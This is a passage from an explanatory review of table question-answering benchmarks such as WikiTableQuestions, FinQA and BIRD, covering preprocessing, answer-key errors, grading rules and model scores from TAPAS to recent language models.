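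An entry such as "3,103 days" might cause less trouble. TAPAS parses numbers in much the same way as an earlier model, Neural Programmer. Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, took their number and date processing from Pasupat and Liang, whose software handled cells like "200 km". Preprocessing code that successive systems have reused therefore does some of the interpretation of values in WikiTableQuestions, but the result is reported as the model's score.

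### Where TAPAS depends on clean tables

Before training TAPAS on questions, Herzig and colleagues trained it to fill in hidden words in 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and the text around them. They used only horizontal tables with a header row and at most 500 cells, because all three test datasets contain only tables of this type. More than half of the 6.2 million were infoboxes, the panels of facts beside many Wikipedia articles, which they turned into tables with a single row of data.

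Without this practice, the version of TAPAS with shorter training scored 17.9% on WikiTableQuestions instead of 29.0%. But the practice material and the tests use the same kind of table, so the scores don't measure how well TAPAS would handle hierarchical headers or labels running down the side.

The model is also limited to 512 tokens for the question and table together. A table with 500 cells would have about one token per cell, but a longer name or number needs several. For the practice stage, the limit was only 128. To fit a table, Herzig and colleagues started with the first word of every heading and cell, then added more words while there was room.

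A third dependence comes from how the TAPAS researchers prepared the training questions. For WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL, they located each answer by matching its text against the cells, and they dropped the question if a text answer matched no cell or more than one. In the Olympics table, they would drop any question whose answer was "Athens", which appears twice, or "United Kingdom", which appears as "UK". TAPAS therefore learned mostly from questions whose answers were spelled the same way in the key and the table. It had little chance to learn what to do when the spellings differed, although the test set still contained such questions.

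### The 2020 scores and what went wrong

| Dataset | Best comparable earlier score | TAPAS |
|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| SQA | 55.1% | 67.2% |
| WikiTableQuestions | 44.5% | 48.7% |

TAPAS scored 48.7% on WikiTableQuestions when it was trained on WikiSQL first, and 42.6% when it was trained on WikiTableQuestions alone. The SQA score is the percentage of individual questions answered correctly. TAPAS answered 78.2% of the first questions in a sequence correctly but only 59.7% of the third, and it got every question right in 40.4% of sequences.

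These scores are now history, but the accompanying error analysis is still useful. Herzig and colleagues went through 200 of the model's predictions on WikiTableQuestions and sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The answer is text that no cell contains in that form | 16% |
| TAPAS selected no cells | 13% |
| The question is ambiguous, the label is wrong or information is missing | 12% |
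| The table is too big for 512 tokens | 10% |
| The question needs a complex comparison of dates | 10% |
| The answer is a difference between two numbers | 2% |
| No clear cause | 37% |

The cases where no cell matches the answer exactly arise because nobody had normalised the values. If a cell reads "Beijing, China" and the answer is "Beijing", TAPAS can only return the whole cell. These cases and the oversized tables account for about a quarter of the errors, and smaller tables with one fact per cell would have prevented most of them.

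Herzig and colleagues also expected TAPAS to fail on questions that need two rounds of aggregation, such as how many actors have an average rating above 4. They found no errors of this kind and concluded that most questions in these datasets are probably not very complex in structure.

### Adding up one number

WikiSQL is a weak test of aggregation. About 17% of the questions in its development set call for SUM, AVERAGE or COUNT, but Herzig and colleagues found that over 98% of these operations apply to one cell or none. The sum or average of a single number is the number itself, so a system can answer such questions by finding the right cell, without doing any arithmetic.

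The likely cause is that the queries were generated randomly. Their conditions often require a column to equal a value taken from one of its cells, and in a small table that value usually matches only one row. For example, one query sums the crowds at Western Oval, an Australian football ground, in a table with one match there. A person who wanted a sum would have chosen a ground with several matches.

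When Herzig and colleagues retrained TAPAS without its aggregation operations, its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 82.6% on WikiSQL, but from 29.0% to 23.1% on WikiTableQuestions. Counting was the one operation that clearly mattered on WikiSQL. TAPAS answered 66.5% of counting questions correctly with it and 28.2% without it. TAPAS could get 28.2% right without counting because the answer to most of these questions is 0 or 1, and a table with numbered rows often has a cell with that digit in it. Its WikiSQL score of 83.6% is therefore good evidence that it could find the right cell in a small flat table, but very weak evidence that it could combine cells.

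The Western Oval question also shows a fault in the answer key. The crowd was 12,500, but the key gives 12. The database had stored "12,500" as text, and the software apparently stopped reading at the comma. Another question asks how many points the visitors scored in a match at Arden Street Oval with more than 31,481 spectators. The only crowd listed for that ground is 8,000, so no row qualifies, yet the key contains a score. Zhong and colleagues meant to keep only queries that returned a result, and this one presumably passed because of the same fault.

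Herzig and colleagues estimate that about 2% of WikiSQL's official answers are wrong. These errors favor systems that write an SQL query and run it on the faulty database. Such a system reproduces the wrong answer and is marked correct, while one that reads the table correctly is marked wrong. TAPAS scored 82.4% against the official answers and 83.6% against recalculated ones.

### WikiTableQuestions in 2025 and 2026

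WikiTableQuestions is still used regularly, and general language models now do far better on it than TAPAS did. *TabTracer* (2026) compares several ways of using the same models. With direct prompting, the open model Qwen3-32B scored 78.6%. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 60.0% when it had to answer directly and 79.8% when it could reason step by step.

| System | Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions |
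|---|---|
| Pasupat and Liang's system (2015) | 37.1% |
| TAPAS (2020) | 48.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, step by step | 80.5% |
| Table-R1 | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Table-Critic, an agent system | 83.9% |
| Code agent combined with Table-R1 | 84.3% |

*Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (Pyo, Seok and Lee, 2026) reports the scores for Table-R1 and the combined system. Table-R1 is a small language model trained to write out its reasoning about tables. Pyo and colleagues built a code agent and trained another small model to choose between the agent's answer and Table-R1's. The code agent scored only about 71% alone, but it solved 315 questions that Table-R1 missed. At least one of the two was right on about 89% of the 4,344 test questions, so a perfect chooser would have scored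 nearly 5 points higher.

None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, which would probably score higher. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the very small GPT-4.1-nano worked through tables with a fixed set of tools and scored 59.2%, with a margin of about 3.5 points.

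Scores also depend on how answers are graded. Pyo and colleagues report "fuzzy match", which ignores minor differences in format. One of their code agents scored 70.9% on fuzzy match and 66.0% on exact match. They also removed thousands separators and standardised column names before running the code, so current systems still get some help with the values. All these scores are for the original tables. RobuT and similar benchmarks have since used the same questions with altered tables.

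A code agent can handle text in a column of numbers, as it did with a table of attendance at GameStorm, a games convention. The question asks for the average attendance at GameStorm 10 to 15. The column has numbers for those six events and "tba" for GameStorm 16. The code selected the six rows, converted the column to numbers, treated anything it couldn't convert as missing, and returned the correct answer, 922. Table-R1 added the six figures correctly to get 5,532, but then divided by 6 and got 918.67.

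The "tba" didn't affect the answer here because the question didn't involve that row. On the altered wrestling table, the same code would treat "eight and a half years" as missing, average the one number left, and return 3,749 without any warning. This is one of the wrong answers TAPAS might have given six years earlier. A language model that reads the table as text has a chance of converting the years, though it may then get the division wrong.

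Models that use code seem to handle blank cells better. One question is which period in a football club's list of sponsors had no shirt sponsor. The answer is 1982–1985, where the cell is empty. Table-R1 received the table as text, in which an empty cell appears only as two consecutive separators. It misaligned the columns and named two other periods, both of which had a sponsor.

### Errors in the answer key

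Some of the remaining mistakes on WikiTableQuestions are errors in the answer key. Pyo and colleagues looked at questions where their code agent and Table-R1 agreed with each other but not with the key. One asks how many away games an American football team won in its 1981 season. The table marks away games with "at" before the opponent's name, and the team won two of them, but the key has 7, the total of home and away wins. Another question asks for the total attendance at a Scottish football club's first ten matches. The figures add up to 76,500, but the key has 76,000.

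Pasupat and Liang required two workers to agree, so in each case two people presumably gave the same wrong answer. That is easy to believe for the away games, where both could have overlooked the word "away", but a little strange for the sum.

Estimates of how common such errors are vary with the definition. Neelakantan and colleagues wrote that 21% of a sample of 200 questions were "not answerable", citing Pasupat and Liang. But Pasupat and Liang reported only that they could not express 21% of the questions in the formal language their system used. Some of these had wrong answers in the key, but others were yes-or-no questions or involved cells with comma-separated lists, and a person could easily answer those. Some systems score 84%, above the 79% ceiling that would apply if 21% of the questions were unanswerable.

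*H-STAR* (2024) describes a system that combines SQL with reasoning in text, and reviews 100 of the system's failures on WikiTableQuestions. It attributes 23 of them to the annotations, against 10 in a matching sample from TabFact. The 23 include ambiguous questions and correct answers in a different format, as well as plain errors. If the same share applied to the 15.7% of questions that Pyo and colleagues' combined system gets wrong, the annotations would account for three or four of those percentage points. Fuzzy matching should lower that figure, since it accepts differences in format. But a better system makes fewer mistakes of its own, so faulty annotations could account for a larger share of its failures.

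Repeated attempts give some indirect evidence about errors in the WikiTableQuestions answer key. *Reasoning-Table* (2025) reports a test in which the open model Qwen2.5-32B answered each training question eight times. It solved 76.8% of the WikiTableQuestions items on one try and only 79.7% within eight, while on FinQA the figure rose from 61.3% to 71.1%. Wrong answers in the key would produce the small gain on WikiTableQuestions, because correct attempts would not match them, but so would a model that keeps making the same mistake. The paper also reports that 86.7% were solved within ten tries in a separate data-preparation step, so many of the unsolved questions must have usable answers.

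Pyo and colleagues corrected the clear errors they had found and rescored the systems. Every rescored system gained between 0.9 and 1.2 points, with one point equal to about 43 questions, and the order of the systems did not change. The combined system rose from 84.3% to 85.3% and Table-R1 from 81.7% to 82.7%. There are probably more errors, because the search started from cases where two models agreed with each other against the answer key. It would miss a wrong answer in the key that one of the models also gave, and correcting that answer would lower that model's score.

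## FinQA: calculations on single pages of financial reports

FinQA contains 8,281 questions about the financial reports of large US companies in the S&P 500. For *FINQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write questions that require a calculation. Two of the researchers had also worked on TabFact, and the team treated tables in much the same way, taking them from real documents and filtering out awkward ones.

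The pages came from FinTabNet, a collection of company reports from 1999 to 2019 with the tables already marked. Chen and colleagues prepared them as follows:

- They kept only pages with at most one table.
- They discarded tables with more than 20 rows, more than two header rows or other nested structures.
- They discarded tables with tedious contents, such as catalogs.
- They merged two-row headers into a single row.

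The FinQA paper describes the restriction to regular layouts as a first step, made "for simplicity". This filter left 12,719 pages. Annotators could skip a page if they found it hard to write a meaningful question, and the finished dataset uses 2,789 of those pages (22%).

The average table in FinQA has 6.36 rows, fewer than half as many as in TabFact, and the surrounding text is about ten times as long as the table. The table alone is enough to answer 62.43% of the questions, and another 14.15% need both the table and the text. The remaining 23.42% need only the text, so they aren't table question answering.

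### A dash that became 2014

Converting FinQA's tables to plain text changed some of the values. One change helps the model by adding a minus sign to negative numbers, which accountants write in parentheses, so a decrease of 30,275 appears as "-30275 ( 30275 )".

Another change is a fault. The text of FinQA contains phrases such as "the company 2019s gross liability", where 2019 is not a year. It is the code for a curly apostrophe in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The same thing can happen inside a table. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025), in *T²-RAGBench*, reprint a page about the software company Adobe from ConvFinQA, a conversational extension of FinQA. Its table breaks down the growth in the cost of subscription revenue, in percentage points:

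| Cause | 2014–2013 | 2013–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center cost | 10 | 11 |
| Compensation and benefits | 4 | 5 |
| Depreciation | 3 | 3 |
| Royalty cost | 3 | 4 |
| Amortization of purchased intangibles | 2014 | 4 |
| Various insignificant items | 1 | 2014 |
| Total change | 21 | 27 |

The 2014 in the amortization row of the Adobe table is a long dash that preprocessing replaced with its Unicode number. A dash in a financial table usually means zero or close to it, and the totals confirm that reading here, since the other entries in the two columns add up to exactly 21 and 27. A program that averaged the row would return 1,009. The error occurs even though the table is small and perfectly regular. Dashes are common in financial tables, so there are probably other cases.

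### Ten operations and the Garmin example

Each FinQA question comes with a short program that produces the answer. The programs can use six arithmetic operations (add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, and test whether one number is greater than another) and four table operations (the sum, average, maximum and minimum of a row). A step can use the result of an earlier step, written as `#0` for the first step, `#1` for the second, and so on.

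The main example in the paper comes from a report by Garmin. The question, which begins "Considering the weighted average fair value of options", is how the number of vested shares changed between 2005 and 2006. Employees can use stock options only after a waiting period, when the options vest. The table lists the average value of an option granted in each year, and a sentence below it gives the total value of the shares that vested.

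| | 2006 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of an option granted (from the table) | $20.01 | $9.48 |
| Total value of shares vested (from the text) | $9,413 | $8,249 |

The program estimates the number of shares in each year by dividing the total value by the value of one option, and then subtracts:

`divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48), subtract(#0, #1)`

The first step gives 470.4, the second gives 870.1, and the difference is −399.7.

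The program's answer must mean a fall of about 399,700 shares, not 400. The same page values Garmin's outstanding options at $204.1 million, so the totals of $9,413 and $8,249 must be in thousands of dollars. The values per option are in dollars, so the quotients are in thousands of shares. The program calculates with the numbers as printed and doesn't convert the units. A model that converted them and answered −399,733 would be more accurate, but a grader that only compared the two numbers would mark it wrong.

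The calculation is also questionable because it treats every share that vested in 2006 as if Garmin had granted the option that year, when an option was worth $20.01. Options usually vest over several years, so many of these were probably granted earlier, when an option was worth much less. In that case, the true number of shares would be higher than 470,000. The opening words of the question suggest this method, so the answer is well defined, but an analyst shouldn't rely on it.

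Most FinQA questions take only one or two steps to answer, since 59.10% of the programs have one step, 32.71% have two and 8.19% have three or more. Division makes up 45.29% of all operations and subtraction 28.20%, because financial analysis often uses ratios and changes between years. Addition and multiplication bring the total to about 94%, and the other six operations, including all four that aggregate a row, make up the rest. FinQA therefore tests whether a system can pick the right two or three numbers and combine them correctly, but it contains very little aggregation over many cells.

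### Scoring the answer or the program

Chen and colleagues score systems on execution accuracy and program accuracy. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the final result of the system's program matches the answer key. Program accuracy is the share for which the system's program is mathematically equivalent to the reference program, which they check by replacing the numbers in both with symbols. Adding two numbers in the opposite order therefore still counts as correct.

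A wrong program can produce the right number by chance, so execution accuracy tends to be too high. Program accuracy tends to be too low because the dataset records only one solution per question, and some questions have more than one valid solution.

One model error they discuss illustrates the difference. The question asks for the percentage change in the total value of a company's non-vested shares. There were 762 shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010 (probably in thousands), at an average value of $42 in both years. The reference program multiplies each number of shares by 42 and then calculates the change. The model's program leaves out the value per share and calculates (713 − 762) / 762. Both return −6.4%, because the 42s cancel out. The model's answer would count as correct under execution accuracy, but the same program would give a wrong answer if the value per share differed between the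 two years.

### The scores in 2021

FinQANet, the system Chen and colleagues built, first uses a template to turn each table row into a sentence, such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%", and picks the three rows or sentences that seem most relevant. A second model then writes a program from them. Like Table-BERT's template, this one needs a single clear heading for each column, so merging two-row headers was useful to the system as well as to the annotators.

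FinQANet reached an execution accuracy of 61.24%. (The paper's introduction gives 65.05%, but the detailed results all use the lower figure.) Two finance professionals who hadn't written the questions averaged 91.16% on a sample of 200, and crowd workers without a financial background averaged 50.68%.

Finding the right facts was part of the problem, even on a single page. FinQANet's score rose to 70.00% when it received the correct rows and sentences instead of choosing its own. By source of evidence, it scored highest on questions that needed only the table (67.38%) and lowest on those that needed both table and text (43.80%). It scored 22.78% on programs of three or more steps.

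### Scores since 2021

Researchers still use FinQA, mostly with general language models, but they grade the answers in different ways. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on the original test questions. Strich and colleagues used reworded questions and a lenient matching rule. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) corrected the test set of CodeFinQA, a version of FinQA with solutions in Python.

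| System | How answers had to match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (2021) | Same result | 50.68% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original CodeFinQA | Within 1% | 60.88% |
| FinQANet (2021) | Same result | 61.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same result in a standard format | 63.21% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same result in a standard format | 68.35% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | Same result in a standard format | 70.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reworded questions | Within 1%, ignoring sign and powers of ten | 76.2% |
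| DeepSeek-R1, corrected CodeFinQA | Within 0.2% | 87.42% |
| Finance professionals (2021) | Same result | 91.16% |

None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. The small models score only slightly higher than FinQANet did five years earlier, but FinQANet had trained on thousands of FinQA questions.

Asking a model to check its own work doesn't help on FinQA. When Guo and colleagues had each of the three models compare its answer with the page and revise it, accuracy fell by about half a point or less. They explain this with a formula for the expected gain from a revision, *mf* − (1 − *m*)*d*, where *m* is the share of the answer that is wrong, *f* is the share of wrong content that the revision repairs, and *d* is the share of correct content that it damages. The gain is positive only if *m* is greater than *d* / (*f* + *d*). On FinQA, their own repair method fixed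 6.8% of wrong content and damaged 8.1% of correct content when they applied it to every answer, so a revision helps only if the answer is more than 54% likely to be wrong, which most answers are not. When they estimated this risk first and allowed only narrow corrections to the riskier answers, scores rose by about three points, to 72.97% for the best model.

### Errors in the answer key

Tang and colleagues had finance graduate students and two chartered financial analysts review the 795 test questions in CodeFinQA. They corrected 55 answers and clarified 58 questions, together 14.2% of the set. For example, some questions asked for "the range of" a set of values, which could mean either 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

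DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 60.88% to 87.42%, even though the new rule for matching answers was stricter. The edited questions were 14.2% of the total, so they can account for at most 14.2 points of this 26.5-point rise. At least 12 points came from other questions, probably because the revision also specified the units, the sign, the number of decimal places and whether the answer should be a percentage. If so, many of the original "errors" were correct calculations in an unexpected format.

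The revision also changed the order of the models. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 0.88 points (seven questions) higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions but 2.01 points lower on the revised ones. Small differences between models on the original test set are therefore hard to trust.

A second audit seems to find fewer faults. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 FinQA errors and attributes 7 to the question or the answer key, 9 to failure to find the right facts, and the other 84 to logical errors. This 7% is a share of errors, whereas Tang and colleagues' 7% is the share of questions whose answers they corrected. For a model that gets 30% of the questions wrong, 7% of errors would be about 2% of the dataset. Part of the gap may come from how the audits classify errors. The "logical errors" include a signed difference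 where the key has an absolute one, and an answer that isn't in the key's percentage format. Tang and colleagues might have treated some of these as unclear questions.

An example in the original paper also looks wrong. The task is to find the net change in tax positions in 2014 from a report by the utility American Water. The table shows an increase of 53,818 and a decrease of 36,528, which makes a net change of 17,290 and matches the difference between the opening and closing balances. The reference program then adds 157 for interest and penalties and gets 17,447. But it has apparently added a balance to a change, because the text gives 157 as the amount at the end of 2014, down from 242 a year earlier. If interest and penalties belong in the answer at all, the program should have added their change, −85, for a total of 17,205.

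### How close an answer has to be

An answer of 17,290 to the American Water question is 0.9% below the key, so it would be marked correct under the 1% tolerance common for CodeFinQA but wrong under the 0.2% tolerance that Tang and colleagues use. A loose tolerance can hide errors in the key as well as errors by the model.

Exact matching has the opposite problem because it rejects correct answers written in a different format, so *Fin-R1* (2025) uses a language model to judge answers instead.

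Strich and colleagues' rule is lenient in another way. It ignores signs, divides the model's answer by the key, and removes the nearest power of ten. The answer counts as correct if the result is within 1% of 1. This works well for the Garmin example, where −399.7 and −399,733 both pass, and it also accepts 0.131 for 13.1%. But it would also accept an increase of 399.7, although the question asks about a change and the number fell. An answer that confused millions with billions would pass too.

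An early experiment shows how much the tolerance can matter. *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (Salles de Padua, Qureshi and Karakaplan, 2023) tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on three versions of the task. Each result is an average over only 20 test questions, so the figures are rough.

| What GPT-3 had to do | Exactly right | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the full page | 5% | 25% |
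| Answer from the relevant facts | 20% | 60% |
| Write a program from the relevant facts, for a calculator to run | 50% | 65% |

When given the relevant facts, GPT-3 often chose a sensible calculation but got the arithmetic slightly wrong. The calculator fixed most of these small errors, so the exact score rose by 30 points and the tolerant score by only 5. A tolerance of 20% is far too wide for finance. Garmin's two totals for vested shares, $9,413 and $8,249, differ by only 14%, so a model that read the wrong year would be marked correct.

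### DocFinQA: the same questions with the whole filing

These experiments gave the model at most the page containing the answer, whereas an analyst would normally start with the whole report. *DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the FinQA pages with the companies' complete annual filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which raised the average length from under 700 words to about 123,000.

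DocFinQA keeps the 7,437 of FinQA's 8,281 questions that could be matched to a filing and a working Python solution. One question asks what percentage of the shares a company bought back in the last quarter of 2012 were bought in December. The answer is 102,400 / 619,314, or 16.5%. Given the right page, this only requires dividing two numbers in the same column, but in DocFinQA the table is on one page of a document that may have more than 150 pages.

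Most of the models Reddy and colleagues tested couldn't read a whole filing at once, so the researchers cut each filing into overlapping passages of about 500 tokens, used a search model to find the ones most similar to the question, and gave the top one or three to a language model. On the development questions, GPT-3.5 scored 67.5% with the original FinQA page and 40.7% with the best search method. On the test questions, that method ranked the right passage first about 35% of the time and in the top three about 55% of the time.

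They also selected 200 questions about filings of at least 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 scored 47.5% on these with the search step. Without it, GPT-4 had to read the filing in parts. It scored 23.0% when it extracted relevant information from each part and 20.0% when it revised a draft solution after each part. Three data professionals with several years' experience of financial documents scored 41.0%, although they had the original PDF, a keyword search and a calculator, and took an average of 25 minutes per question.

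These are old models, and the results without search would probably be much better today. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, can take in about a million tokens, enough for almost any filing. Humans may have scored low because DocFinQA keeps the original wording of the questions, and a question that is clear beside one page can be vague beside a whole report. One question asks for Kellogg's "average cash flow from 2004 to 2006". An annual filing gives separate cash flow totals for operations, investment and financing, so a reader who hasn't seen the intended page has to guess which one the question means.

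### T²-RAGBench: finding one page among thousands

Strich and colleagues made the search harder by not naming the document, so they first had to rewrite the questions. Four financial experts reviewed a sample of the original questions from FinQA and two related datasets, and judged that only 11.8% had a single correct answer when the page wasn't given. After Llama 3.3 70B added details such as the company and the year, more than 90% did.

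The question "What is the growth rate in net revenue from 2010 to 2011?" was rewritten to name Entergy, an electricity company, and to mention the "mark-to-market tax settlement sharing" and the "retail electric price". Both phrases are row labels in the table that contains the answer. A real user who hadn't seen the page wouldn't know them, so the rewritten question makes the page easier to find than a natural question would. The company name is also slightly wrong, because the page is about Entergy Louisiana, a subsidiary.

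Rewriting the questions had little effect on accuracy. When Llama was given the right page, its scores on the original and rewritten questions differed by at most 2 points in each dataset. The results below are for the FinQA questions, with 2,789 pages to search.

| What Llama 3.3 70B received | Right page included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The right page | 100% | 76.2% |
| Three pages, found by searching summaries | 59.4% | 47.2% |
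| Three pages, found by keywords and meaning | 53.0% | 41.7% |
| Three pages, found by meaning alone | 49.7% | 39.5% |
| Only the summaries of three pages | 59.5% | 27.3% |
| No page | – | 7.9% |

The best method searched short summaries of the pages and then gave the model the corresponding full pages. When the model received only the summaries, the search was just as successful but accuracy was 20 points lower, because the summaries left out figures needed for the calculations.

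Failed searches explain almost all of the drop from 76.2% to 47.2%. If Llama answered 76.2% of the questions correctly when the right page was among the three, and 7.9% when it wasn't (its score with no page), its expected score would be 0.594 × 76.2 + 0.406 × 7.9, or 48.5%. That is slightly above the actual 47.2%, so the two extra pages did little harm. The estimate assumes that questions with easily found pages are about as hard to answer as the rest, but the same calculation comes within about 2.5 points of the actual scores for the other two methods that supplied full pages.

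### Finding the page and reading an untidy table

Neither DocFinQA nor T²-RAGBench measures how well a model reads tables with a difficult layout, because every answer still comes from a small, regular table on a page that passed FinQA's filter. The drops of 27 and 29 points come from having to find that page. The drop on T²-RAGBench may understate the difficulty of searching a real archive. All 2,789 FinQA pages in its collection passed the filter, whereas a real archive would also include the pages that Chen and colleagues rejected.

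The two problems aren't completely independent, because a badly converted table is harder to find as well as to read. Reddy and colleagues compared two tools for turning the filings into text. One made for financial documents preserved the tables' structure better than a general tool for web pages, and the search model then found the right passage more often. When they gave a language model the filing's raw code, including the formatting tags, accuracy was close to zero. Their main results all use the better tool, so DocFinQA involves a lot of preprocessing even though it starts from complete documents.

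A benchmark of bank reports comes closer to measuring the two effects separately. For *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues collected 209 reports, averaging almost 200,000 words each, from 24 European and American banks and wrote 999 questions about standard figures such as total assets. They didn't filter the reports by table layout. Every answer is a single reported value, so the questions need no calculation beyond converting it to millions.

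Miola and colleagues scored the search first, then scored the answers only for questions where the search had found the right passage. On these questions, which were essentially lookups, an ordinary language model got 44.6% right and a reasoning model got 79.0%, both models dating from late 2024 or early 2025. Untidy tables may explain some of the errors, but the reports also use technical terms, mix units and repeat figures from earlier years, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

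To isolate the effect of layout, an evaluator would have to give the model the right page every time and change only the table. The pages that FinQA's filter rejected would be a good starting point, since the model could be given each one without a search. FinSheet-Bench does something similar with financial spreadsheets in their original layout.

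## BIRD: databases whose values need interpreting

Entries in working databases are often harder to understand than those in Wikipedia tables and company reports, because the people who set the databases up used codes and abbreviations. BIRD is a benchmark of 12,751 questions about 95 databases of this sort. A model answers each question by writing an SQL query, a task called text-to-SQL. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced BIRD in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* because earlier text-to-SQL benchmarks, such as WikiSQL, had few rows of data and did little to test whether models understood what the values meant.

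An average BIRD database has 7.3 tables and about 549,000 rows, while an average WikiSQL table has 17 rows. About 80% of the databases came from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and from a public repository in Prague. Li and colleagues built the rest from open tables and standardised their schemas. The databases have clean layouts but often messy values, so BIRD is a good test of how systems perform when nobody has interpreted the categorical values in advance.

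### From "weekly issuance" to a Czech code

Some values in BIRD are codes, such as `C` for a basketball player who plays center. Others must be reformatted before a calculation. One database stores salaries as text with "US$" and commas, which a query must remove before it can convert the salaries to numbers and average them. Column names can be unclear too, such as `A2` for the names of districts in a database from a Czech bank. Each database comes with description files that spell out abbreviated column names and explain some of the values.

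One question about the bank is "Among the weekly issuance accounts, how many have a loan of under 200000?" With the table names written out, the query in the answer key amounts to this:

```
SELECT COUNT(loan.account_id)
FROM loan JOIN account
  ON loan.account_id = account.account_id
WHERE account.frequency = 'POPLATEK TYDNE'
  AND loan.amount < 200000
```

The query matches each loan to its account, keeps the weekly accounts with loans below 200,000, and counts them. `POPLATEK TYDNE` is Czech for roughly "weekly fee". A model could write the rest of the query correctly but use `frequency = 'weekly'`, and it would get a count of 0 with no error message. The program that missed "U.S." in the table of five orders failed in a similar way. If somebody had replaced the Czech codes with English words such as `weekly` beforehand, the model's query would have been correct.

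Knowing Czech helps only a little, because the query needs the exact string, in capitals and without accents. A model that can run queries could list the different values in the `frequency` column and recognise the right one. If it can't run queries, someone has to supply the string.

### What the hints contain

BIRD provides this information in most cases. When the annotators wrote the SQL for the answer key, they also recorded any outside knowledge they used, and models can receive it as a written hint with the question. Li and colleagues sort this knowledge into four types. Their shares add up to more than 100% because a question can need several types.

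| Type of knowledge | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a value | 70.1% | "Center" means `pos = C` |
| Calculation | 24.5% | How to compute a percentage |
| Domain knowledge | 23.6% | A hematocrit (a blood measurement) above the normal range means `HCT > 52` |
| Synonym | 7.2% | "Women" means clients listed as female |

Li and colleagues tested models with and without the hints. The results below are for the test set, which they kept private so that models couldn't have seen it in training.

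| Who wrote the SQL | Without hints | With hints | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, trained on BIRD | 11.17% | 24.05% | 12.88 |
| ChatGPT | 26.77% | 39.30% | 12.53 |
| Claude 2 | 34.60% | 49.02% | 14.42 |
| GPT-4 | 34.88% | 54.89% | 20.01 |
| Data engineers and database students | 72.37% | 92.96% | 20.59 |

The accuracies are long out of date, but the gains from the hints are still informative. Without hints, people lost about as many points as GPT-4, although they kept 78% of their original score and GPT-4 kept only 64%. Evidently, even experienced annotators couldn't work out everything in the hints from the question and the database.

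Interpreting values accounts for only part of the 20 points GPT-4 gains from hints. Many hints supply a formula or a medical threshold, which a model would still need if every code were in plain English. Hints can also help a model find the right column. *DIVER* (2026) points out that hints often share literal text with the query in the answer key, so a model can copy a whole condition without working out which column it belongs to.

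Some hints define a term in the question. For a question about what percentage of certain recipes are sodium-free, the hint defines "sodium-free" as `sodium = 0`. During training, a model in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) used `sodium < 5` instead. It may have learned this from US food-labelling rules, which allow the term for less than 5 milligrams per serving. Both definitions are defensible, and nothing in the column shows which one the annotator meant.

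The 2023 models also had to write their queries without looking at the data, so part of the gain came from information that a user with access to the database could have looked up. *SEED* (2025) argues that every type of hint except the calculations can be worked out from the schema, the description files and sample values. *Companion Agents* (2026) tested a version of this idea on the RSL-SQL system, which scored 64.67% with the hints and 51.96% without them. When other programs searched the database and wrote substitute hints, it scored 56.45%, recovering about a third of the loss. The 20 points are therefore better understood as the value of an expert's notes on each question. Measuring the effect of the codes alone would require hints that only explain values.

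### How the annotators made the answer key

Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question. If their queries returned the same result, Li and colleagues accepted it, reasoning that two skilled people are unlikely to make the same mistake on a large database. Otherwise, experts discussed the question until they agreed.

A model's query is correct if it returns the same result as the query in the answer key. The comparison ignores row order and duplicates, because the annotators couldn't agree on when a list should show each value only once. This doesn't help with counts, where duplicates change the number. One question in the training set is how many male users posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The original query counted tweets instead of users, so a man with five popular tweets counted five times, and it used a threshold of 10 likes instead of 1,000.

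The BIRD team found errors in the development set early. A clean-up in September 2023 raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%, according to the project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

### Faults in half the questions

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found that 263 (52.8%) of the 498 distinct questions in Mini-Dev, which the BIRD team had selected from the development set, still had at least one fault. An AI agent ran test queries on each question and reported possible faults, which the researchers checked by hand. They also looked for similar faults elsewhere in the same databases. The total includes 161 questions found faulty in an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

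| Fault | Questions affected |
|---|---|
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 152 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 |
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | 77 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 |

The most common fault is a failure to interpret the database's values correctly, which is the skill BIRD tests. For example, a database of California schools has a column called `rtype`, where `S` marks a school rather than a district. The description file labelled this column "unuseful", and several queries about schools left out the condition `rtype = 'S'`. Another query looks for the slowest lap in a motor race by sorting times stored as text. Alphabetical order puts an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one, so the query can pick the wrong driver.

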